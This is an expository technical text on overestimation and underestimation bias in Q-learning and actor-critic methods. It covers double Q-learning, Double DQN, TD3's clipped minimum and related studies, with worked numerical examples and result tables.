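This bias can persist even with a lot of data. In an example from Murphy, an agent can end the episode at once with a reward of 0, or move to a state B where every action gives a random reward with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Ending the episode is better. If B has ten actions and the agent has tried each of them 100 times, each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate is then −0.1 + 0.154 on average, or about 0.05, so moving to B still looks better. After 400 tries of each action, the highest estimate is about −0.02 on average, and the agent's preference is usually correct.

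### When the bias vanishes

The overestimation is largest when all actions are equally good. If one action is so much better than the rest that its estimate is always the highest, the maximum is that action's estimate, which is right on average. With uniform errors, this happens when the best action's true value exceeds the others by at least 2ε.

In state S2 of the three-state chain, the two actions differ in value by 0.171, so errors with ε below about 0.085 cause no bias there. With ε = 0.3, the ranges of the two estimates overlap and the maximum is too high by about 0.04 on average, compared with 0.1 if the two actions were equally good. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near its maximum in navigation tasks, where many small movements lead to almost equally good places, and closer to zero in games, where few moves are good.

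The bias also depends on how the errors are related. In the two-action example, if the estimates are always both +1 or both −1, the maximum averages 0 and the bias disappears. Smith and Winkler expected estimates in practice to share some of their errors, which would reduce the bias. A neural network's outputs share most of their parameters, so the formulas for independent errors may overstate the bias in a deep critic.

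### A lower bound without independence

Van Hasselt and colleagues prove a result that makes no assumption about how the errors are related. Take a state where all *m* actions have the same true value V*. Suppose the errors of the *m* estimates add up to zero and their mean square is C, which is above zero. Then

$$\max_a Q(s,a) \ge V^*(s) + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

To see why, let B be the square root and suppose that every error were below B. The errors sum to zero, so at most m − 1 of them can be positive. If k are positive, their total is below kB and their squares sum to less than kB². The negative errors have the same total size, so their squares sum to less than k²B². All the squared errors together then sum to less than k(k + 1)B², which is at most m(m − 1)B² = mC. But they sum to exactly mC, so at least one error must reach B.

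With five actions and C = 1, the maximum is at least 0.5 too high. It is exactly 0.5 too high when four errors are +0.5 and the fifth is −2. Because the lower bound describes this unusually favorable arrangement, it falls as the number of actions grows, even though the typical bias rises.

The result is consistent with the case in which shared errors remove the bias, because the theorem requires the errors in a state to add up to zero, and they don't when the estimates are all too high or all too low. The theorem applies to the part of the error that differs between actions, which is also the part that can change the agent's choice.

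Because the theorem involves no probabilities, the errors can come from any source. Van Hasselt and colleagues illustrate this with ten actions that all have the same value in each state. They fitted a separate polynomial for each action to exact values at a few sampled states, leaving out different states for different actions. The samples had no noise, but the highest of the ten curves was still above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial matched every sample exactly but gave even larger overestimates, because it was less accurate between them. DQN, which learned from deterministic Atari games, overestimated values in all 49 games they tested.

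### How bootstrapping compounds the bias

Let *b* be the average amount by which the maximum is too high because of fresh noise. Each update then adds γb to the discounted error from the next state. These additions build up in the same way as a constant Bellman error, so far from the end of an episode the value error settles at

$$\frac{\gamma b}{1-\gamma}$$

With b = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this is 9.9. Most of it builds up over many steps. The error is 0.95 ten steps from the end and 4.5 sixty steps from the end.

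The calculation assumes that *b* is the same everywhere and never shrinks. When values are stored in a table, averaging over more and more samples removes the noise, and Q-learning eventually reaches the optimal values if the step sizes decrease suitably. Thrun and Schwartz expected a network of limited size to keep some error no matter how much data it receives.

They also calculated when overestimation would stop an agent from learning the best route. In their setting, moves have certain outcomes and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal. The correct values rise as the agent gets closer to the goal, and the agent relies on this order to find its way. If every maximum is too high by b = 0.1 and the discount factor γ is 0.95, the final move has a value of 1, but the move before it gets 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, so being farther from the goal looks better. In general, the order reverses if γ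 is above 1/(1 + b), which is about 0.909 in this example.

A single overestimated update can put two values in the wrong order. Suppose all the values along a path of *L* steps are correct except the first, which the critic now updates. The correct difference between the first two values is γᴸ⁻¹ − γᴸ, and their order stays correct only if this is at least γb. A discount factor near 1 makes the two values nearly equal, while a low one makes both of them tiny, so the difference is small either way. For 60 steps, the discount factor that allows the largest *b* is about 0.983, and *b* can then be at most 0.0063. With five actions, ε must then be below 0.00943, which is less than 1% of the final reward. The limit on ε is 0.065 for ten steps and 0.00055 for a thousand.

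These limits assume that the actions in the next state are equally good. They also describe averages, so an agent that exceeds them won't fail in every run. Thrun and Schwartz tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle, with a reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for a collision. The robot had five actions, each with its own function approximator. Of the six kinds of approximator tested, the best stored past examples and interpolated between them. It learned well at moderate discount factors but failed completely at 0.98 and above.

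In one of the less successful networks, the learned values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return could be higher than 1. Thrun and Schwartz attribute this to overestimation, but under the uniform-noise model, the errors would have to be very large. At γ = 0.95, an excess of 10 requires b = 0.53, which means errors of up to 0.79 in each estimate. This network had a linear output layer, so its values had no upper limit. A version with the same type of hidden units and a bounded output did much better, so runaway bootstrapping may have contributed.

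### Roulette

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) shows how large the bias can become even without a neural network. An agent at a roulette table can place any of 170 different $1 bets or walk away with $0. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, and each bet returns the agent to the same state. The best policy is to walk away, so a bet is worth about −$0.05.

The experiment updated all 171 actions in every trial, with γ = 0.95. After 100,000 trials, Q-learning's estimates for every bet were between $22.63 and $22.67 when the step size was 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of updates so far. With a step size of 1/*n*^0.8, they were between $9.58 and $9.64. Since all the bets had similar values, the high average wasn't due to a few outliers.

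The bets have such similar estimates because they all lead to the same next state. Early on, a few lucky wins make some bets look very valuable, and taking the maximum adds the highest of these values to the target of every other bet. By the end, the random results have mostly averaged out, but the inflated values remain. A bet at $22.65 has a target of about 0.95 × 22.67 − 0.05 = $21.48, so the estimates are falling, but each update now closes only a hundred-thousandth of the gap.

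If we ignore new noise, the inflated value shrinks in proportion to *n*^−0.05 when the step size is 1/*n*, so halving it takes about a million times as many trials. With the other step size, halving it takes only about 3.4 times as many. Both versions converge to the right answer in theory, but the one with step size 1/*n* would be badly wrong for any practical length of training.

This bias differs from deliberate optimism, which raises estimates for actions the agent has seldom tried. In the roulette example, the estimates were still inflated after the agent had tried every bet 100,000 times.

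### Why overestimates can outlast underestimates

The maximum treats high and low errors differently. If one action's estimate is too low, another action may supply the maximum instead. But a poor action with an inflated estimate can become the maximum and enter the targets. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, starts from two inequalities that express this. Let e(s, a) be the critic's output minus Q*(s, a), and let a* be an optimal action. Then

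$$e(s,a^*) \;\le\; \max_a Q(s,a) - V^*(s) \;\le\; \max_a e(s,a)$$

The left side involves only an optimal action, while the right side involves the largest error of any action. Lee uses these limits to derive separate bounds on how quickly negative and positive errors shrink. The bound for positive errors is never faster than the bound for negative errors and is sometimes much slower.

In Lee's example, a single state has two actions that both give a reward of 0 and return to the same state, so every true value is 0. The first action's estimate starts at −20 and the second's at +1, and nine updates in ten go to the first action. With γ = 0.9, a step size of 0.05, and each update replaced by its average, the first action's estimate reaches 0 within about 70 steps. It then rises above 0, because its target is 0.9 times the second action's estimate, which has fallen only to 0.97. This positive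 error in the second action's estimate takes nearly 1,400 steps to halve.

The uneven updates matter here. If the frequently updated action had started too high and the other too low, both errors would have shrunk at nearly the same rate. Lee notes that the results are upper bounds and do not prove that Q-learning's average error is positive. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) proves that the average error never falls below zero if the initial errors average zero. A critic whose estimates start at zero in a task with positive rewards doesn't meet this condition and may underestimate for some time before any overestimation appears.

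The bias also limits how fast Q-learning can learn. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on Q-learning's error, and its proof includes a state with two equally good actions to capture overestimation. Part of the proof analyzes a copy of the algorithm started from the exact optimal values, which removes the effect of a poor starting point.

### Many actions, noisy rewards and long horizons

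Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, measured the effect of large action sets in a task with one state. Every action gave a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, so the true value was 0 throughout. With γ = 0.95, Q-learning's highest estimate at the end of training was:

| Number of actions | Highest estimate |
|---|---|
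| 20 | 24.64 |
| 40 | 32.84 |
| 60 | 36.72 |
| 80 | 39.60 |

The estimate rose by 61% between 20 and 80 actions. For normally distributed errors of a fixed size, the expected maximum would rise by only about 30%. A likely reason is that the agent tried one action per step, so with more actions it had fewer samples of each and noisier estimates. With 40 actions, quadrupling the standard deviation of the reward noise from 5 to 20 almost exactly quadrupled the highest estimate, from 16.30 to 65.30.

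An agent that explores by favoring high estimates can partly correct the bias, because it retries inflated actions and learns that they are worse than estimated. Van Hasselt points out this advantage, but *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* warns that favoring high estimates also makes exploration less useful and slows learning.

The step size also affects the bias. Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, used a small grid in which each step before the goal gives a reward of −12 or +10 at random. The starting state is worth about 0.36 at γ = 0.95, and standard Q-learning with a decreasing step size overestimated it by 14.43. A constant step size of 0.05 reduced the error to about 0.1. This was the best of several values they tried, so it may not work as well elsewhere.

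They also trained a DQN to balance a pole on a cart, with a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. At γ = 0.999, the network estimated the starting value at about 1,640, which was 1,459 above the correct value of about 181. Even balancing the pole forever would earn a discounted return of only 1,000. At γ = 0.97, the error was only 3.47, and the agent balanced the pole equally well. The factor γ/(1 − γ) is about 31 times as large at the higher setting, but the error was about 420 times as large, so compounding of a fixed bias can't explain the whole difference. Lowering γ also changes what the critic predicts and could make an agent ignore distant rewards.

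The simplest correction would be to subtract the bias, if its size were known. Thrun and Schwartz suggested adding an artificial penalty to each action, but van Hasselt notes that the right amount depends on the number of actions and on the unknown distributions of rewards and transitions. Double Q-learning does not need this amount because it uses one set of estimates to choose the action and another to value it.

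## Double Q-learning and Double DQN

In double Q-learning, the agent keeps two tables of action values, Q_A and Q_B, and trains them on different samples. When it updates one table, it uses that table to pick the next action with the highest estimate and the other table to estimate that action's value. If a lucky sample has inflated an action's estimate in Q_A, the estimate in Q_B probably doesn't have the same error.

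### The algorithm

In the version that van Hasselt published in 2010, each step of an episode goes as follows:

1. In state *s*, choose an action *a* with the help of both tables, and observe the reward *r* and the next state *s′*. In his experiments, van Hasselt averaged the two values of each action and applied ε-greedy selection to the averages.
2. Choose at random which table to update.
3. If the choice is Q_A, find the action *a\** with the highest value in Q_A at *s′*. Then move Q_A(s, a) toward a target that takes the value of *a\** from Q_B:

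$$Q_A(s,a) \leftarrow Q_A(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma Q_B(s',a^*) - Q_A(s,a)\,]$$

4. If the choice is Q_B, do the same with the tables swapped.
5. Move to *s′* and repeat until the episode ends.

Suppose *r* is 0, γ is 0.9, and the values at *s′* are 3 for going up and 2 for going down in Q_A, but 1 and 2.5 in Q_B. Ordinary Q-learning with table A alone would use the target 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. Double Q-learning also picks going up when it updates Q_A, but it takes the value from Q_B, so the target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. When it updates Q_B, it picks going down and takes the value from Q_A, so the target is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.

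Double Q-learning needs twice the memory of Q-learning, and each table receives only half of the updates. It still converges to Q* under essentially the same conditions. To prove this, van Hasselt writes the target for Q_A as the ordinary Q-learning target plus γ[Q_B(s′, a\*) − Q_A(s′, a\*)]. He then shows that the difference between the two tables converges to zero, so the extra term vanishes.

### Why the estimate is not too high on average

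Van Hasselt's Lemma 1 concerns a single set of actions with true values Q(a). Let μ_A(a) and μ_B(a) be independent, unbiased estimates of these values, and let *a\** be the action with the highest μ_A. The double estimator is μ_B(a\*), and the lemma states that

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_B(a^*)] = \mathbb{E}[Q(a^*)] \le \max_a Q(a)$$

To prove it, suppose that the estimates in A pick action *j*. The estimates in B are independent of this choice, so μ_B(j) still averages Q(j). Averaging over all possible picks gives

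$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_B(a^*)] = \sum_j P(a^* = j)\,Q(j)$$

This is a weighted average of true values, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and it is strictly lower unless A always picks one of the best actions. If all actions are equally good, A can't pick a worse one, so the double estimator is unbiased, even though the ordinary maximum is most inflated in this case.

A two-action example shows both biases. One action is worth 0 and the other Δ, and every estimate is 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. For Δ between 0 and 2, A picks the worse action only if it overestimates that action and underestimates the better one, which happens a quarter of the time. The true maximum is Δ, but the double estimator averages 0.75Δ and the ordinary maximum averages 0.75Δ + 0.5.

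| Δ (value of the best action) | Average of the maximum | Its bias | Average of the double estimator | Its bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | +0.375 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| 1 | 1.25 | +0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 1.625 | +0.125 | 1.125 | −0.375 |

Above Δ = 2, the noise can't change the order of the actions, so both biases are zero. Between 1 and 2, the double estimator has the larger bias. The table also favors the double estimator, because both methods get equally noisy estimates. With a fixed amount of data, each of its two estimates would use only half the samples, so they would be noisier and it would pick the wrong action more often.

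The double estimator is too low only relative to the value of the best action. At Δ = 1, an agent that acted on the estimates in A would earn 0.75 on average, which is also the double estimator's average. The double estimator is therefore an unbiased estimate of the value of this agent's policy, which sometimes chooses the wrong action.

Van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, explains that no estimator of the maximum is unbiased for every set of normal distributions. The true maximum has a sharp bend where one action overtakes another, and an estimator that varies smoothly with the data can't reproduce the bend unless its location is known. He treats the double estimator as a form of cross-validation, which uses one part of the data to select an action and another part to score it. For two actions, he proves that the size of the bias is less than the square root of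 the summed variances of the estimates used for selection. In the example above, this limit is 1.41, and the actual bias never exceeds 0.5.

The lemma covers one estimate in isolation. Double Q-learning updates each table toward targets that contain the other table's values, so the tables are not fully independent. Bootstrapping also carries underestimates back to earlier states, as it does overestimates.

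### Better behavior without better estimates

Van Hasselt tested the algorithm on roulette, where it showed no significant underestimation, and on a small grid with the same random rewards of −12 or +10 per step as in Wagenbach and Sabatelli's later experiment. These average −1, and any action in the goal state gives +5 and ends the episode. The best route takes five actions, so with γ = 0.95 the starting state is worth

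$$5\gamma^4 - (1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3) \approx 0.36$$

Over 10,000 runs of 10,000 steps each, double Q-learning learned clearly better policies than Q-learning and earned much more reward per step. But its highest estimate for the starting state was hardly closer to the true value of 0.36 than Q-learning's.

High scores are therefore weak evidence that a critic is accurate, because a greedy agent only needs the critic to rank actions correctly. Both critics would have given misleading estimates of the reward the agent could expect from the starting state.

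### Double DQN

DQN already has two sets of values, because it keeps a target network alongside the network in training, often called the online network. In 2016, van Hasselt and colleagues used this for a small change to the algorithm. With θ for the parameters of the online network and θ⁻ for those of the target network, the two training targets are:

$$y^{\text{DQN}} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

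$$y^{\text{Double DQN}} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\, \theta^-\big)$$

DQN uses the target network both to choose the next action and to estimate its value. Double DQN chooses the action with the online network instead, but still estimates its value with the target network. Suppose the online network's values are 5.2 for going left and 5.0 for going right, and the target network's values are 4.7 and 5.1. DQN uses 5.1, while Double DQN chooses going left and uses 4.7. For the same pair of networks, Double DQN's target is never higher than DQN's, because the maximum over the target network's values is at least as large as any one of them.

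The separation is only partial, since the target network is an earlier copy of the online network and shares many of its errors. Right after each copy, the two networks are identical, so the same action has the highest value in both, and the Double DQN target equals the ordinary Q-learning target. The two targets then differ as training changes the online network, until the next copy.

### The Atari results

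Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN and Double DQN on 49 Atari games, using settings that earlier researchers had tuned for DQN. DQN overestimated in every game, but by very different amounts. The most extreme cases they show are Asterix and Wizard of Wor, where they had to plot the estimates on a logarithmic scale. In both games, DQN's scores fell as its estimates rose, while Double DQN learned much more steadily. Because only the target differed, this is good evidence that overestimation contributed to the falling scores. In Pong, DQN played optimally even though its estimates were slightly too high.

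To combine games with different scoring systems, the study puts each score on a scale where 0% is the score from random play and 100% is a human tester's score. In one test, each episode began with up to 30 steps of doing nothing and lasted up to five minutes. In the other, agents started from one of 100 positions taken from a human expert's play and had up to 30 minutes. The second test makes it harder to succeed by memorizing a sequence of moves.

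| Test | Measure | DQN | Double DQN | Double DQN, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do-nothing starts | Median | 93.5% | 114.7% | – |
| Do-nothing starts | Mean | 241.1% | 330.3% | – |
| Human starts | Median | 47.5% | 88.4% | 116.7% |
| Human starts | Mean | 122.0% | 273.1% | 475.2% |

The tuned version of Double DQN updates the target network a third as often, so the two networks are identical less of the time. It also explores less and slightly changes the last layer, so its higher scores don't measure the effect of lower overestimation alone.

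The results varied considerably from game to game. With do-nothing starts, Double DQN scored higher than DQN in 30 games and lower in 18, and neither scored at all in Montezuma's Revenge. In Road Runner, the score rose from 233% with DQN to 617% with Double DQN, but in Centipede it fell from 63% to 21%.

### When underestimation keeps itself going

Double Q-learning's underestimates can also do lasting harm. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a two-state example. In *s*₀, the agent can stay, for a reward of 1.1, or leave for *s*₁, for a reward of 1. In *s*₁, every action gives 1 and returns to *s*₁. With γ = 0.99, staying forever is worth 110 and leaving is worth 100. The critic's estimates contain fresh noise between −1 and 1 at every update, far too little to hide a difference of 10.

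But the difference is 10 only if the critic already values *s*₀ at 110. If it values *s*₀ at 100.162 instead, the target for staying is 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.162 = 100.26, just 0.26 above the target for leaving. With this much noise, the critic then picks staying only 62.2% of the time. The true value of a policy that stays with that probability is 100.162, so the critic's low estimate persists.

Ren and colleagues found three values of *s*₀ that an average update leaves unchanged:

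| Value of *s*₀ | Chance of picking "stay" |
|---|---|
| 100.162 | 62.2% |
| 101.159 | 92.9% |
| 110 | 100% |

Small deviations from 101.159 grow, so the critic tends to settle near one of the other two solutions. Noise can, by chance, move it away from the lower one, but this may take a long time. In a simulation with normally distributed noise, nearly a third of 1,000 runs had not reached the best solution after 200,000 updates.

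They also prove that every such solution is the true value of some stochastic policy, provided the noise in the two estimates is independent. A critic stuck at 100.162 therefore gives the correct value for an agent that chooses actions as unreliably as the critic's noisy estimates would lead it to, but not the value the agent could achieve.

Ordinary Q-learning would do no better in this example. The two actions in *s*₁ are equally good, so taking the maximum adds an average of 1/3 at every step, and the value of *s*₁ rises from 100 to about 133. Solving for *s*₀ with the same noise gives a value of about 133.5, and the agent chooses to stay only about 60% of the time.

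Ren and colleagues' remedy is to plan in a simplified model built from the agent's past experience and use the result as a minimum for the target. This improved scores on a range of Atari games. Errors in the model could raise the target too far, so they build it to err on the low side.

### Speed and final accuracy

Splitting the updates between two tables also affects how fast the agent learns. *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2020) compares the errors that remain in Q-learning and double Q-learning after long training, with step sizes that shrink in proportion to 1/*n*. If double Q-learning uses twice the step size to make up for the halved updates, the mean squared error of either table is at least as large as Q-learning's, but the error of the two tables' average is exactly equal to Q-learning's.

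The proof assumes that both algorithms converge and that there is only one optimal policy. Under these assumptions, the estimates late in training are accurate enough that both algorithms always pick the optimal next action. The maximum then no longer causes bias, and the remaining error is sampling noise. The result therefore applies to the end of training, while the main benefit of double Q-learning comes earlier.

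Weng and colleagues also measured how quickly each method learned to balance a pole on a cart, using a table of 72 states. Q-learning took 645 episodes on average to find a good policy. Double Q-learning was much slower with the same step size, but with twice the step size it took 518 episodes, or 488 if the agent also used the average of the two tables.

Other researchers have looked for a compromise between the two biases. Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, note that double Q-learning learns more slowly than Q-learning when rewards have little or no randomness. In the deep version of their method, the agent picks the next action by the highest value of

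$$\beta\,Q(s',a;\theta) + (1-\beta)\,Q(s',a;\theta^-)$$

and values it with the target network. Setting β = 0 gives DQN, and β = 1 gives Double DQN. Larger values penalize actions whose estimates have recently fallen. In a simplified setting with independent estimates, some value of β removes the bias completely, but nobody knows in advance which one. Zhu and Rigotti suggest values from 2 to 4, or more if rewards are very noisy.

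The best balance between Q-learning and double Q-learning may differ from state to state. *ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which the agent first goes left or right and then picks one of several actions with random rewards. The left side is better on average. If the right side is much noisier or offers more actions, Q-learning can overestimate it and choose wrongly, while double Q-learning can err by underestimating the left side. The ADDQ algorithm learns the distribution of each action's returns instead of only the average. It relies more on double Q-learning where an action's returns vary a lot compared with those of the other actions in the same state, and more on Q-learning elsewhere.

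### Training two critics in a deep network

Double DQN trains only one critic. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, carried the original idea over more fully by training two, each with its own target network. When the agent updates critic 1, the target is

$$y_1 = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta_1^-);\, \theta_2^-\big)$$

and the target for critic 2 has the indices swapped. Each critic trains on its own random batches from a common replay buffer. In the main version, called DDQL, the critics are two output layers on top of one shared network. Nagarajan and colleagues also tested a version that shares only the early, image-processing layers and another with two separate networks.

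They trained each algorithm five times on 57 Atari games. To measure overestimation, they compared the critic's predictions with the returns of a nearly greedy policy at intervals during training. For DDQL, they used the mean of the two critics' predictions.

By this measure, Double DQN still overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge. DDQL also overestimated, but by less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games. It performed better over the course of training in 47 games. Its combined score, the average of the middle half of all human-normalized scores, was 31% higher.

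The less the critics shared, the lower their estimates were. The version with partly shared layers often underestimated, and the one with separate networks did so even more. The partly shared version's combined score was 32% above Double DQN's. The version with separate networks, which is closest to the original algorithm, gained the least, at 23%. In the game Venture, DDQL ended training with an average score of 1,160 and Double DQN with 629, but the version with separate networks scored 0. In Demon Attack, that version scored 99,211, compared with 10,496 for DDQL and 9,060 for Double DQN.

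DDQL also makes half as many training updates per step of play as Double DQN, which could by itself slow the buildup of overestimation. To check this, Nagarajan and colleagues doubled DDQL's update rate on 11 games. It still overestimated less than Double DQN, although its scores fell. Halving Double DQN's update rate didn't improve its scores, so the lower rate alone can't explain DDQL's advantage.

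On the same 11 games, they also gave each critic a separate replay buffer, so that no transition trained both. DDQL's average overestimation moved closer to zero, but its scores were slightly lower. When the critics also had separate networks, the estimates fell further and the scores became much worse. Each critic then had only half the data to learn from and no shared layers to make up for it.

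## Clipped double Q-learning in TD3 and larger critic ensembles

Actor-critic methods for continuous actions are prone to maximization bias, even though they never take an explicit maximum over actions. Training moves the actor toward actions with higher estimates, and some estimates are high only because of an error. In 2018, Fujimoto and colleagues showed that this inflates the critic's estimates. To counter it, they built TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic policy gradient), which trains two critics toward a target computed from the lower of their two estimates.

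### How an actor finds overestimated actions

The proof concerns an actor that outputs a single action for each state. It compares two small updates of equal length to this actor. The first climbs the gradient of the learned critic Q̂ and produces the policy π_approx. The second is hypothetical, because it climbs the gradient of the true value function Q^π, and it produces π_true. A small step along a function's gradient raises that function at least as much as any other step of the same length, so each policy does best by the function it climbed:

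$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{Q}(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[\hat{Q}(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))]$$

$$\mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{true}}(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))]$$

Now assume that the critic is not too low on average for the actions of π_true, so that the right side of the first line is at least as large as the left side of the second. Linking the two lines gives the third inequality:

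$$\mathbb{E}[\hat{Q}(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))] \ge \mathbb{E}[Q^\pi(s,\pi_{\text{approx}}(s))]$$

The critic therefore overestimates the actions that the actor has just learned to take, or at best gets their average right.

Suppose an action has two components, *u* and *w*, both initially 0. The true value is 10 + *u*, but the critic estimates 10 + *u* + *w*. A step of length 0.1 along the true gradient changes only *u*, so the true value and the estimate both become 10.1. A step of the same length along the critic's gradient raises *u* and *w* by 0.071 each, so the estimate becomes 10.14 while the true value becomes 10.07.

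If the critic in this example were 1 too low everywhere, it would still underestimate by 0.93 after the step. The proof also covers only one small update, and Q^π is still the value function of the old policy. Overestimation is a larger concern over many updates, because the next training target uses the action the actor now prefers. Bootstrapping then passes the inflated value to earlier states, and the actor learns from those estimates too.

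Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training DDPG, an earlier algorithm with one actor and one critic, on the simulated robots Hopper and Walker2d. Over a million training steps, the critic's average estimate was clearly higher than the average return on both robots. In *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) later measured DDPG's average error near the end of training as 315 on Hopper and 391 on Walker2d.

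### Why Double DQN's method did not help

The closest equivalent of Double DQN for an actor-critic method is to take the next action from the current actor π and its value from the target critic Q̄:

$$y = r + \gamma\,\bar{Q}(s', \pi(s'))$$

In Fujimoto and colleagues' tests on the simulated robots Hopper and Walker2d, the actor-critic version of Double DQN overestimated values about as much as DDPG. The actor changes slowly and the target networks follow closely behind, so the current and target networks have nearly the same errors.

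The TD3 paper also tests the original form of double Q-learning, with two actors and two critics, where each critic's target uses the other critic's value. This reduced the overestimation but did not remove it. The two critics are not independent, because they learn from the same replay buffer and from each other's estimates. In some states, the second critic gives the first actor's action an even higher value than the first critic does, and the first critic's estimate is probably already too high.

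### TD3's target and its delayed actor

Clipped double Q-learning prevents this by using whichever estimate is lower. TD3 has one actor, two critics and a target network for each of the three. Both critics train toward the same target:

$$y = r + \gamma \min_{i=1,2} \bar{Q}_i\big(s',\, \bar{\pi}(s') + \epsilon\big)$$

Here π̄ is the target copy of the actor, and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, cut off at ±0.5. The target uses the lower of the two critics' values, so it can never be higher than the target from the first critic alone. If the first critic values the next action at 50, the target uses 46 when the second critic's value is 46, and 50 when it is 55.

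A critic can have a narrow peak where one action looks much better than its neighbors, and a deterministic actor may settle there. Adding noise to the action averages the estimate over nearby actions, which flattens the peak.

TD3 also updates the actor and the target networks only once for every two critic updates. Fujimoto and colleagues motivate this delay with a test on Hopper. When they kept the policy fixed, the value estimates settled at similar levels with or without slow target networks. When the actor was also learning, the estimates diverged without slow target networks. The delay gives the critics time to reduce their error before the next actor update. TD3 trains the actor to maximize the first critic's estimate, not the minimum of the two.

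Fujimoto and colleagues then removed or replaced one part at a time. The table gives average returns over ten runs at the end of a million steps.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without delayed updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Without noise in the target | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
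| Double Q-learning instead of the minimum | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| Double DQN instead of the minimum | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Removing the minimum over the two critics reduced the return by about 80% on Ant and by over 40% on Hopper and Walker2d. Removing the delay or the noise had less effect on most tasks. On HalfCheetah, however, the agent did slightly better without the minimum, and the Double DQN version did best. Adding only the minimum to the basic algorithm raised the return on Ant from 564 to 3,819 but lowered it on HalfCheetah from 8,401 to 6,470.

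Nagarajan and colleagues point out that clipped double Q-learning differs substantially from double Q-learning, despite the similar name. Double Q-learning uses one critic to choose an action and another to value it, whereas TD3 has a single actor and trains both critics toward the same deliberately low target.

### The bias of the minimum

The lower of two unbiased estimates is too low on average. Suppose the critics' errors, X and Y, are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The smaller of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them:

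$$\min(X,Y) = \frac{X+Y}{2} - \frac{|X-Y|}{2}$$

The first term averages zero. The difference X − Y is normal with a standard deviation of σ√2, so its absolute value averages 2σ/√π. Half of that is σ/√π, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(X,Y)] = -\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx -0.56\sigma$$

This bias has the same size as the maximization bias for two equally good options but the opposite sign, and it accumulates through bootstrapping in the same way. If nothing offset it, a bias of −0.56σ in every target would add up to about −56σ at γ = 0.99.

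Two things do offset it. The actor's search pushes the estimates up, and the critics share some of their errors. Saglam, Duran and colleagues (2021), in *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods*, allow for both. If each critic is too high by *m* on average and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the expected error of the minimum is

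$$m - \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\pi}}$$

With ρ = 0.9, the second term is only 0.18σ. If each critic is too high by 1 on average, the minimum is too low on average once σ exceeds 1.8 for independent critics, or 5.6 for critics with ρ = 0.9.

The penalty also depends on how much the critics disagree. With independent errors, the formula gives a state worth 10 an average value of 9.4 if σ = 1 and 7.2 if σ = 5. Fujimoto and colleagues see this as an advantage because it steers the agent toward states whose value estimates vary less. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) treats it as a source of persistent underestimation. That paper keeps the minimum but adds a training penalty for disagreement between the critics.

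### Whether underestimates are harmless

Fujimoto and colleagues expected some underestimation and considered it far preferable to overestimation. The actor moves toward actions the critic overestimates, and their inflated values enter later targets, but it avoids actions the critic underestimates, so those errors have less chance to spread. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches a version of this argument, in which underestimation may slow the policy's improvement, while overestimation can drive the actor toward actions that only appear to have high value.

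The argument holds for an isolated error on one action, but the minimum lowers the estimates of all actions, including the one the actor picks, whose estimate enters the next target. Chen, Chen and colleagues found average errors for TD3 of −23 on Hopper, −82 on Walker2d, −187 on Ant and −238 on HalfCheetah. Saglam and colleagues saw the gap between estimated and true values keep growing on Ant as the agent improved, but level off on Humanoid and Swimmer. TD3's critics overestimated at first and underestimated only later in training.

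Underestimation can also keep an agent away from good actions for a long time. Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) show this with a small task in *Maxmin Q-learning*. The agent can go right, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or left to a state with eight actions, each of which gives a random reward between μ − 1 and μ + 1. When μ was 0.1, going left was better, and ordinary Q-learning learned to do so fastest. Double Q-learning underestimated the value of the left state and settled on a worse policy. When μ was −0.1, both learned to go right, and double Q-learning was faster. Overestimation draws the agent toward states with noisy rewards, which helps if those states are good and wastes time if they are bad.

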